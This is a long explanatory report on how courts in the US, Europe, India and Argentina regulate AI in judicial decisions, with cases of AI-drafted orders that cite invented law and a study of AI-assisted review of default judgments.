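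The bill became Chapter 637 of the 2025 acts after the governor recommended changes, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 July 2025. The final text, section 19.2-11.14 in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), has no sole-basis rule. It requires the judicial officer or other person charged with a decision to make it, and it forbids any decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It covers every stage from pretrial detention to parole. It defines a tool as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, which probably includes the risk scores in Virginia's sentencing guidelines.

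The statute doesn't define "involvement". A judge who signs a list of fifty recommended outcomes is involved in all fifty decisions, but the statute provides no test for whether the judge made them, which matters more. Any use of a recommendation remains open to challenges "permitted by law", but the statute gives defendants no new grounds for one.

### California: checking the output

California regulates how judges and court staff check AI output, but not who makes the decisions. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains Rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80, both effective from 1 September 2025. They apply only to generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images, so they don't cover conventional risk scores.

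Rule 10.430 required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy covers all use by court staff, and judges' use for anything other than deciding cases. Staff and judges covered by the policy must take reasonable steps to verify the material and correct errors, and must label any work given to the public that consists entirely of AI output. Standard 10.80 covers judges when they are deciding cases, and it is less strict. A judge "should" take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material that others prepared, and should consider whether to disclose its use. A judge who issues a ruling written wholly by AI therefore doesn't have to label it, only to consider disclosing the use of AI, although a press officer who publishes a notice written the same way must label it.

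A judge could ask a chatbot which side should win, confirm that every case it cites is real, and adopt its answer without going against either text. That judge would have checked the argument for errors but might not have decided whether it is better than the other side's. Anyone who objected would have to rely on the code of judicial ethics, which the committee, in its comment, tells judges to bear in mind.

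### Two uses of "determine"

The judiciary of England and Wales set out its AI policy on 9 October 2026. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) commits it to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the main restriction, that AI "must not determine the outcome of a case". AI also may not displace a judge's own reasoning or discretion, and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

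The part about displacing reasoning goes further than *Loomis*. If a judge takes the reasons from software but would have reached the same result anyway, the software hasn't determined the outcome, but it may well have displaced the judge's reasoning. The statement is weaker on enforcement. It guides the senior judges and officials who adopt AI tools, and a steering group oversees the tools' development and use. Because the statement is a policy rather than legislation, it is unclear whether someone who lost a case could rely on it in an appeal.

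India has published detailed rules, but only as a draft. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) went out for comment in June. ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026) reports that the Chief Justice was still calling them a draft on 1 October, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran also called them a draft in late November.

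The Indian draft forbids any judicial outcome reached "solely on the basis of AI-generated information" and makes the human judge "the determinative authority" in all adjudicative decisions. A judge who has the power to reject a recommendation arguably remains the determinative authority even without ever using that power. The rule in *Loomis* applied "determinative" to the score instead, so a judge could break it by giving the score too much weight. The Indian draft does more to protect the defendant through a separate requirement that AI output on questions of adjudication or sentencing be "advisory only" and that the judge evaluate it independently.

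The draft bans all risk scoring, including for bail and for predicting reoffending. COMPAS would be unlawful in an Indian court however little weight a judge gave it. The ban avoids having to determine whether a score informed a decision or decided it, but it leaves judges to predict by intuition who will come back to court.

The draft is less strict about checking. It defines "human-in-the-loop" as mandatory human review and verification, but another regulation lets the responsible officer skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. Administrative tools that the court has certified as reliable need no case-by-case check. One Indian court has gone further than the draft. *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026) reports that the court's policy forbids AI in any form of decision-making and in preparing judgments, but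 allows it for research.

### Italy reserves the steps as well as the result

Article 15 of Italy's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, reserves to the *magistrato* (a judge or prosecutor) every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and adopting rulings (quoted in Riva Crugnola, 2026). A judge who lets software decide which of two witnesses is credible breaks this rule, even if the judge then writes the whole ruling unaided.

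In July 2026 Italy's judicial governing council, the CSM, updated its recommendations on AI and tried to separate reconstructing what happened from evaluating evidence. The distinction isn't always clear. A program that lists bank transfers by date only reconstructs what happened, but one that lists them by how suspicious they look evaluates evidence. A summary of a long witness statement falls somewhere between, because summarizing requires choosing what to leave out.

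### "Final decision" and "preparatory task" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them, but it doesn't give courts a test for setting aside a judgment. It lists as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also includes the statement that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This statement is in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but aren't binding by themselves.

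The binding duties concern human oversight. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A court could meet all these requirements even if its judges never disagreed with the software.

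Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. A system can qualify by performing only a "preparatory task" for a human assessment. The recitals list indexing, searching and translating initial documents as examples. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their finances or behaviour. The supplier makes the first assessment of whether the exemption applies, and must document it.

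The exemption is reasonable for an index, but preparatory work can also determine the outcome of a case. Suppose a defendant writes, in another language, "I may have hit him", and the software translates it as "I hit him". The judge still makes the final decision, but bases it on a confession the defendant never made.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes the administration of justice. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a European law can be "in force" during a transition period before its obligations become enforceable. Systems on the market before the new date are generally exempt from the duties unless someone significantly changes their design, though a separate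 rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts that require such a decision, for explicit consent, and for laws that permit automated decisions with suitable safeguards. Read literally, Article 22 looks easy to avoid, because an organisation could have an employee sign whatever the software produced.

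The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general description but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

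The Court held that producing the score was still an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. It relied on a finding by the German court that referred the case that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain the score, and lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates it.

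SCHUFA's argument is close to the one that succeeded in *Loomis*, where the company kept its weights secret and the judge officially made the decision. The Wisconsin justices looked at one judge's stated reasons in a single case and upheld the sentence because there were other good reasons for it, whereas the European judges looked at what usually happens to people after a low score. Statistics like those from Virginia would be useful evidence under the European test, even though they can't show that a score decided any particular defendant's sentence.

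The judgment doesn't directly apply to criminal sentencing, because the GDPR excludes the work of police, prosecutors and criminal courts. A separate directive covers that work and contains a similar ban on solely automated decisions. The Court also didn't define "draws strongly", so it is uncertain whether the ruling would cover a case where a low score led to refusal 70% of the time.

### One official under every wording

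Suppose a court official decides whether people who can't afford the fee for a lawsuit may sue without paying it. Software reads each application and the attached bank statements, recommends granting or refusing the waiver, and drafts a short reason. In one year the official handles 1,000 applications, spends about two minutes on each, and follows the recommendation in 980 of them. The table treats every rule as if it covered this official, although Virginia's, for example, covers only criminal cases.

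| Words | Where they appear | Does the official break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool must not be "determinative" | *Loomis* | No, if the official gives independent reasons that support each result |
| Tool must not "determine the outcome" | England and Wales | Yes, wherever the result would otherwise have been different, but this is hard to prove |
| Judge is "the determinative authority" | India's draft | Probably not, but two minutes may be too little for the independent evaluation it also requires |
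| "Sole basis" | Virginia's early bill | No, if the official also relied on something else in the file |
| "Involvement" of a human | Virginia's law | Probably not |
| Reasonable steps to "verify" | California | Not if the official checks the figures against the bank statements |
| Decisions on facts and evidence "reserved" | Italy | Yes, wherever the official adopts the software's assessment without making one |
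| "Final decision" | EU AI Act, recital | Probably not, because the official can refuse any recommendation |
| "Preparatory task" | EU AI Act, exemption | The software doesn't qualify, because it recommends a result, but the 98% rate breaks no oversight duty by itself |
| "Solely automated" | GDPR, after SCHUFA | Probably, if a recommended refusal nearly always leads to a refusal and no exception applies |

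As with judges who agree with risk scores, the 98% figure alone doesn't show how many decisions the software changed. If the official would have reached the recommended result without the software in 970 of the 1,000 cases, it may have changed as few as 10. If the official would have done so in only 800, it changed at least 180. A court could estimate how often the official would reach the recommended result alone by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of applications.

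It also matters which recommendations the official rejects. Suppose the software recommended 900 waivers and 100 refusals, and the official followed all but 20 of these recommendations. The agreement rate is 98% whichever 20 the official rejected. If all 20 were recommended refusals, one in five people facing a refusal got a waiver. If all 20 were recommended waivers, all 100 people facing a refusal were refused, and only this second pattern resembles that of SCHUFA's customers.

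### How much human involvement is enough

None of these rules sets a minimum amount of time, reading or independent thought. The EU's data protection authorities give the most useful guidance in their guidelines on Article 22, adopted in 2018. They advise that human oversight must be meaningful and "not just a token gesture", and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The fee official has the authority, but whether two minutes is long enough to consider the data depends on how many bank statements the file contains.

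There are good reasons not to write a numerical standard for human review into law. An official who had to reject 5% of recommendations would start rejecting sound ones to meet the quota. If the law required ten minutes per file, the official could leave the file open and do something else. But without any standard, courts and agencies can describe almost any signature as human involvement.

Most of the rules also don't cover whether a person should form a view before seeing the recommendation. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, thinks this matters for judicial independence. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* quotes her warning about "hidden dependencies that shape the answer" before the judge has finished reasoning. She fears that courts will move gradually from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised outcomes. No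 single step would clearly break a rule that reserves the final decision to a judge.

The GDPR requires the organisation responsible for the data to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an agency in the fee official's position would need evidence that its oversight was meaningful. Virginia's statute doesn't put that burden on the state. A defendant who suspects that an official simply approved the software's recommendation would have to find a ground for objecting, then prove it without knowing how long the official had the file open or what else was in the queue.

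## When AI drafts the ruling

California and England both allow judges to prepare rulings with AI. In March 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, one of the largest American trial courts, announced a pilot of Learned Hand, software made for this work. About half a dozen of the court's civil judges can use it. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, started the company behind the software in 2024.

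### From the file to a signed ruling

Suppose a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor and sues. The supermarket asks for summary judgment, a ruling that ends the case without a trial because the important facts are not really in dispute. Each side files a brief, sworn statements and transcripts, several hundred pages in all.

The judge or an assistant loads these papers into Learned Hand, which summarizes them. The judge can then ask it about the law. Samantha Jessner, a judge in the pilot, told Wu that she asks for the controlling California authorities on a subject. The software can also suggest a result and write it up as a tentative ruling, in a style based on samples of the judge's writing. Court officials say in the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* that the judge must review and edit this draft before adopting it. Many California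 judges publish a tentative ruling shortly before the hearing so that the lawyers can argue against it. After the hearing, the judge can change the ruling before signing the final order.

Klapper says a feature called Deep Verify checks every sentence of a draft against its sources and gives the judge links to them. That should catch most invented cases, but it is less help with omissions. In the supermarket case, a cleaner testifies that the floor was dry ten minutes before the fall, and another customer swears she saw water there half an hour before. The timing matters because a shop is usually liable only if it had a reasonable chance to find the spill. A draft ruling that mentions only the cleaner could favor the supermarket even though every sentence is true and every link works. The judge would notice the omission only by reading the shopper's evidence, which the software is supposed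 to save the judge from doing. A good lawyer would point out the missing witness at the hearing, but a shopper without a lawyer might not know to.

The pilot costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027. The judges will mostly use the software to review and summarise many kinds of civil motions, including motions for summary judgment and for approval of class-action settlements. The contract also allows its use for some requests from people already convicted of crimes, but no criminal court in the county uses the software yet. Klapper argues that it could reduce delays. When he was a clerk, cases sat on his desk for nearly a year because he couldn't find five free hours to read the motions.

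### How many judges draft with AI

Very few federal judges said at the end of 2025 that they used AI to draft rulings. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey that December to 502 randomly chosen judges out of the country's 1,738, and 112 replied. This is the survey that Rodriguez co-authored. About 22% of the respondents used AI at work weekly or daily. Of the 110 who answered a question about particular tasks, 30% used it for legal research, but only two used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three used it to edit them.

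Two judges also ticked "make decisions" and five ticked "inform decisions". The question did not define either phrase, so those two judges may have let a chatbot decide who won the case, or they may have meant something much milder.

These numbers are probably too low. Fifteen judges said they used at least one AI tool in their work, then said a few questions later that they didn't use AI at work. More than three-quarters of the judges in the sample never replied, and a judge who lets software write opinions has an obvious reason not to reply. The survey also came before the Los Angeles pilot.

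Judges often don't know how their staff use AI. For almost every task, judges reported more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, and Jaitley and colleagues think the judges still underestimated their staff's use. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI in chambers, and a fifth prohibited its use. One judge described a law clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake.

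### Drafting after the decision and before it

Jessner and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that they, like Rodriguez, decide first and then use AI to draft. The software therefore cannot suggest the result. But judges sometimes find while writing an opinion that their decision is hard to justify, and change it. A language model can write fluent reasons for either side, so a judge who hands over the writing may never notice the problem. The judge could ask for a draft in favour of each party and compare them, though that means more reading.

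A judge such as Rodriguez can say that he decides before AI drafts the ruling, but this is also hard to prove because the finished ruling would look the same if he didn't. In February 2026, Judge Edith Jones of the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court questioned in a footnote whether Rodriguez had used AI improperly to decide an election case. Zeller, in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, replied that the article Jones cited didn't support the suggestion.

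Learned Hand can also draft a ruling before the judge has decided, and Nathan Hochman, the county's chief prosecutor, objects to that. He told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when a law clerk writes it. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously, said that even a judge who rejects the draft has used it as the reference point. Hochman does not object to AI that saves time on repetitive work.

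The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring, replied that research attorneys and clerks have long helped judges with summaries, research and drafts, and that this "does not supplant" the judge's independent role. This is a strong defence of the practice's legality. Even Chief Justice Hughes, who insisted in *Morgan* that the official who decides must consider the evidence, let subordinates sift and analyse it first. But Hochman was complaining about influence, and he had already said that clerks' drafts influence judges too. Oftring's reply shows that courts have long accepted this risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

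A clerk's draft also differs from Learned Hand's because the judge chose the clerk, knows the clerk's habits, and can ask what gave the clerk trouble or which argument nearly won. A clerk who is too quick to dismiss injury claims affects one judge's cases, but the same tendency in Learned Hand could affect every courtroom that uses it, and each judge would see only a few slightly one-sided drafts.

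### Orders written by the winning side

Courts already have rules for drafts written by someone much less neutral than a clerk. Trial judges often ask the winning party's lawyer to write the order, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered the practice in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson sued Bessemer City, North Carolina, for hiring a man instead of her as recreation director. The judge announced in a short memorandum that Anderson had won, gave some reasons, and asked her lawyer to write fuller findings. The city filed detailed objections, and the judge's final version differed from the lawyer's draft.

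The Court criticised judges who copy a winning party's findings word for word. But it held that even copied findings are the judge's own, and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. In Anderson's case, it saw no reason to doubt that the findings reflected the judge's own conclusions.

*Jefferson v. Upton* (2010) is a more troubling example. Lawrence Jefferson, whom Georgia had sentenced to death, argued that his trial lawyers had failed to investigate a childhood head injury. A state judge rejected the claim in an order the state's lawyers had written. According to Jefferson, the judge had asked them for it privately, given him no chance to respond, and signed it unchanged, although it described evidence from a witness who never testified. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the order was valid. It noted that *Anderson*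 had not dealt with a judge who asks one side for findings in private, gives the other side no chance to criticise them, or adopts findings whose text suggests that the judge may not have read them.

An AI draft is safer than one by the winning lawyer in one way, which is that the software has no client. But a judge knows the lawyer wants to win and reads the lawyer's draft with that in mind, while a draft from the court's own software looks neutral even when it leaves out much of the evidence. The other side normally sees a lawyer's proposed order and can object, but a judge may use an AI draft without telling anyone. Under California's rules, judges should consider disclosing that they used AI but don't have to disclose it. If a court posts the draft as a tentative ruling, the parties can at least criticise the reasoning, much as Bessemer City did.

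*Anderson* supports a judge who decides first, gives reasons, and then uses AI to write them out. It gives less support to a judge who reads the software's proposed ruling before forming a view and signs it with light edits. An appeals court may treat both rulings as the judge's own, because the rule in *Anderson* depends on the signature. Someone who wants to show that the judge didn't actually decide needs evidence in the ruling's text, such as a reference to a witness who doesn't exist.

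### When the lawyer's draft contains invented cases

AI has made this kind of evidence more common. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman asked to reopen her divorce. The trial judge refused in an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared, which cited two cases that did not exist. When she appealed, the husband's brief cited more invented cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected AI, though no one had admitted using it. The court vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

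A California appeal with a similar mistake ended differently. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that had stayed with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's cousin and lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a California Supreme Court ruling on the emotional wellbeing of people in custody disputes. The volume and page she gave belong to a criminal case. Munoz had found *Twigg* in a Reddit article about pet custody.

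A court commissioner acting as a temporary judge denied Torres's request after a hearing and told Torres's lawyer to write the order. Her draft cited two nonexistent cases, including *Twigg*, as grounds for ruling against her own client, and the commissioner approved it. The appeals court held that the commissioner was wrong to rely on invented law, but upheld the ruling because Torres's lawyer had written the order and had not objected to the citations, according to the opinion reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* The court also fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the state bar, according to *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Bonar had defended *Twigg* on appeal with a made-up date and more fake references, and conceded that some of this may have come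 from AI.

The false content is plain, but there is less reason to think the commissioner surrendered the decision. The commissioner heard both former partners testify and denied the request before anyone wrote the order. Munoz had cited *Twigg* in her papers before the hearing, though, so the invented case may have affected the ruling as well as the explanation. The appeals judges could not find out whether it had, because Torres had chosen to appeal without a record of what was said in court.

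A month before this decision, Mixon (2026) argued in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that California appeals courts should automatically reverse any ruling that rests on fabricated authority, without requiring the losing party to show harm. Mixon is a managing attorney in another district of California's Court of Appeal. The title refers to an old rule that an appeals court may uphold the right result even if the trial judge gave the wrong reasons. Mixon responds that an appeals court can't review reasoning based on unreliable authority.

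The argument is persuasive where the winner's lawyer supplied the fake case, as in *Shahid*. It is weaker in the dispute over Kyra, where automatic reversal would have given Torres a new hearing because of a mistake in his own lawyer's draft. A dishonest lawyer on the losing side could even put an invented case into the order so that it would be reversed later. But under the forfeiture rule the client suffers for the lawyer's carelessness, and the rule can't help when the other side does object. In *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*, Volokh (2026) reports that a California judge in *H.C. v. Contreras*, a dispute over a protective order for a child, relied on a fictitious case although opposing counsel had "directly and swiftly" pointed out the errors.

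California's standard on checking AI output appears to cover only judges and staff who use the technology themselves. Eight days after deciding the *Campos* appeal, the court added a footnote saying it is "equally important" for other judges to check the citations in orders that lawyers give them to sign. In *Don't sign blind*, Barmann (2026), a supervising judge, takes the case to mean that judges now share the duty to make sure the law they cite is real.

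In 2026, two Georgia appellate courts reviewed orders drafted by lawyers that cited hallucinated cases, meaning cases that AI had made up. In *Payne v. State*, decided in May, the state's supreme court punished the lawyer and told the trial court to issue a new order without the hallucinated cases. A month later, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the Georgia Court of Appeals examined an order drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer that relied on at least one hallucinated case. The order also misquoted real cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent, applied federal law on motions to dismiss and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. Berman reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that the appeals judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had missed all these errors, and reminded lawyers and judges of their duties "yet again".

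The *Payne* remedy makes sense only if the decision is still sound without the false citations. That may be true when a routine order contains one bad reference. In *Grant*, a judge who had thought about which law applied would probably have noticed at least one of the mistakes, so the order is fairly good evidence that the judge did not examine the reasoning before signing, though the appeals judges stopped short of saying so.

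### Two federal judges withdraw their orders

In July 2025 two federal judges had to withdraw rulings after lawyers found false quotations and other errors in both. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had ruled in a class action by investors. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Wingate blamed a law clerk's use of AI. Neals blamed an intern's use of AI and then banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers.

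Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the lawsuit and two officials whom nobody had sued. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order also quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and three other things that its text doesn't mention, cited declarations from four people who don't appear in the record, and said without evidence that three universities had already cancelled programmes.

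The state's lawyers raised the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order, removed the original from the public docket and refused to restore it. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he defended this by saying he was allowed to correct "clerical mistakes" and that neither side had asked him to cancel or change the order itself.

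After Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about the errors, Wingate (2025) explained more in an October letter to the federal courts' administrative office. He said that the clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket, and that someone had then posted an early draft that had skipped the usual reviews. He called this "a lapse in human oversight" and said the mistakes did not affect his core legal reasoning. A second clerk now reviews every draft before he sees it, and staff attach a printout of every case cited.

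The replacement order still cited a case that doesn't exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which suggests that the accidental posting of an early draft wasn't the only problem. *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a post on the well-known law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed this out on 30 July. In August, Wingate incorporated the replacement order, including the fake case, into his next ruling, a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the case ends. The new checks in his chambers may well be good, but they came too late for this ruling.

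### The appeal in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

Mississippi appealed the injunction, and three judges of the Fifth Circuit heard the case on 31 August 2026. The state's lawyer, Anthony Shults, argued that the law binds public institutions and their teachers, not students, and that a state may control what its teachers teach. Rob McDuff, representing the teachers, students and parents, replied that the law was too vague to follow. He asked whether its restriction on "engagement" with certain ideas meant a class could no longer discuss race or sex at all.

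Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*, also report that, in the argument about AI, Shults wanted a different judge to take over. McDuff agreed that the errors were serious, "but it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. One of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision, according to Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. McDuff had a point, because nobody has produced evidence that the software recommended a result. But his answer doesn't settle the judge's question, because a false report that three universities had cancelled programmes could make the need for an emergency order look greater, even if a person made the final choice.

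On 22 October the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a new judge. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the proceedings "a botch job" and accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications".

Smith also found legal errors that had no proven connection with AI. The plaintiffs wanted the court to block provisions of the law entirely, before anyone had enforced them. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody*, a judge must first work out everything such a law covers, then decide whether its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, quotes Smith's complaint that Wingate had dismissed this test. Wingate thought it enough that the plaintiffs had named programmes and books "arguably on the chopping block". Smith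 objected that Wingate had accepted their claims "with barely a glance" at the state's arguments and had overlooked that several provisions may simply prohibit discrimination that was already illegal.

These legal errors would have been enough to vacate the injunction even if no one in Wingate's chambers had used AI. The invented material mattered more to the decision to assign a new judge. The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces that part of the reasoning. Wingate had "merely excised" the false facts without explaining why his order should still stand. Smith took this as a sign that Wingate would find it hard to drop views based on those facts, and thought the embarrassment might tempt him to prove his first answer right.

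This is stricter than the remedy in *Payne*, and it seems better where the false material is part of the argument. If a judge blocks a law partly because three universities have cancelled programmes, and then learns that there is no evidence they did, deleting the sentence removes part of the justification. The judge needs to say whether the remaining facts are enough. Wingate maintained that the false claims had played no part in his reasoning, but he never explained why they were in the order.

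The case undoubtedly involved false content, but it doesn't prove that a machine made the decision. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. The remark is a jab at Wingate, not a finding about who did the reasoning. On surrendered judgment, the opinion more specifically accuses Wingate of accepting the plaintiffs' case without analysing it himself, which judges could do long before AI.

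Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with the last paragraph of the opinion, so the harshest criticism comes from two of the three judges. She added that the new judge should examine the law more fully and make sure teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate.

### A conviction annulled in Argentina

In October 2025 an appeals court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had left a chatbot's message in the written judgment. The message offered a revised version of one section, ready to copy and paste. The appeals judges ordered a new trial before a different judge.

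The message mattered because the judge was supposed to have written that section, and the appeals court could no longer tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own. It did not misstate any fact or cite a fake case. *Chubut* is therefore closer than *Fitch* to a true case of surrendered judgment, though the judge may have decided on guilt first and used the chatbot only to polish the wording. The defendant would probably never have known about the chatbot if the judge had deleted one line before signing.

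### Drafts in benefit appeals

Agencies decide many disputes that never reach a judge, and the people who decide them have little time for each. In 2024 Nevada approved a contract of about $1.4 million for Google software to help with unemployment benefit appeals. Under the plan, the software would draft a decision from the hearing transcript in minutes, and a human referee would review the draft before the agency sent it out. Officials expected the software to replace hours of writing in some cases.

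A referee who has just heard the worker and the employer testify is well placed to notice a mistake in the draft. A referee who opens the draft weeks later, with dozens of others waiting, may remember little of the testimony and have only the transcript to check it against. Suppose a worker testified that she told her manager about a medical appointment, but the draft says she missed her shift without notice. If the referee signs it, the worker can go to court, but a court reviewing an agency's decision generally accepts its findings of fact when some evidence supports them. If the manager had denied hearing about the appointment, the court could uphold the finding based on that denial, even if the referee never chose between the two accounts.

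## How well people catch errors in machine-prepared case reviews

Nevada's referees for benefit appeals and the Los Angeles judges who use Learned Hand both have to notice when a draft misstates the testimony. The most useful study of how often people in this position succeed comes from the same Los Angeles court, and concerns cases in which nobody else is likely to spot an error. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited the court's past rulings, then tested an AI tool for checking such cases.

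### Debts that nobody disputes

Like the borrower who owed $90,000, people who never answer a lawsuit risk a default judgment. Defendants answer only 6% of debt collection suits in the Los Angeles court. One reason is that lenders sell unpaid debts to debt buyers, which may resell them. People who don't know about the sale often don't know whether or how to respond, according to *Default Prove-Up Process* (2014), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature. Once the court enters the default, defendants can no longer argue that they don't owe the debt.

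A lawyer for the borrower would point out if the debt was too old or if the company couldn't prove it owned the debt. In a default case, only the court is left to check. California requires debt buyers to file specific evidence, partly because their requests used to arrive without enough of it. The research attorneys on the court's staff must verify over a dozen points in a file that averages about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the attorneys spend four minutes on each.

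To find out what gets past this review, the researchers trained law students to check 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted judgment. The students spent about 14 minutes on each file. Three students checked each file separately, and the researchers treated the majority view as the right answer.

They concluded that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases, for instance because the company had sued too late. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, because the company had asked for more than it claimed in its original complaint. In 32%, the company should have corrected its papers first. The court had not rejected any request in the sample on any of these grounds.

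Los Angeles sends as many as 30,000 requests a year to staff for review. If 4% of those ended in a judgment that the court should have refused, that would affect 1,200 people. The estimate is rough, because the audit covered only debt buyers, who tend to have poorer records than the original lenders, and because the auditors disagreed with one another too often on some requirements. A defect in the papers also doesn't show that the borrower owed nothing, and many of the 32% probably did owe the money.

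### From a scanned file to a recommendation

The researchers built a tool called the Default Assistant together with the court's judges and attorneys. To check, for example, whether the complaint gives the date of the borrower's last payment, software first turns the scanned pages into text and stores each page separately. It then retrieves the four or ten pages that seem closest in meaning to the question and passes them to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, which picks out the relevant sentences and tables.

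Ordinary software looks for each of these passages in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact wording, and discards any passage it can't find. The model then uses the remaining passages to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and numbered citations. Clicking a citation opens the original page with the passage highlighted.

The assistant repeats this for every part of every requirement and flags the whole requirement if any part fails. The staff attorney and the judge still make the decision.

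### What 66 law students did with it

For the trial, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, which a court attorney helped design. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real files, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups used the same checklist of seven requirements.

With the assistant, average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%. Time spent on each requirement fell by about 13 seconds, or 26%. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows how often each group, and the assistant without human review, reached the right answer.

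| What the reviewer checks | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the company sued within four years of it | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Evidence supports the borrower's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Evidence supports every later sale of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
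| A contract or statement shows that the borrower agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Someone who knows the records has sworn to them | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| The company asks for no more than it did in its complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

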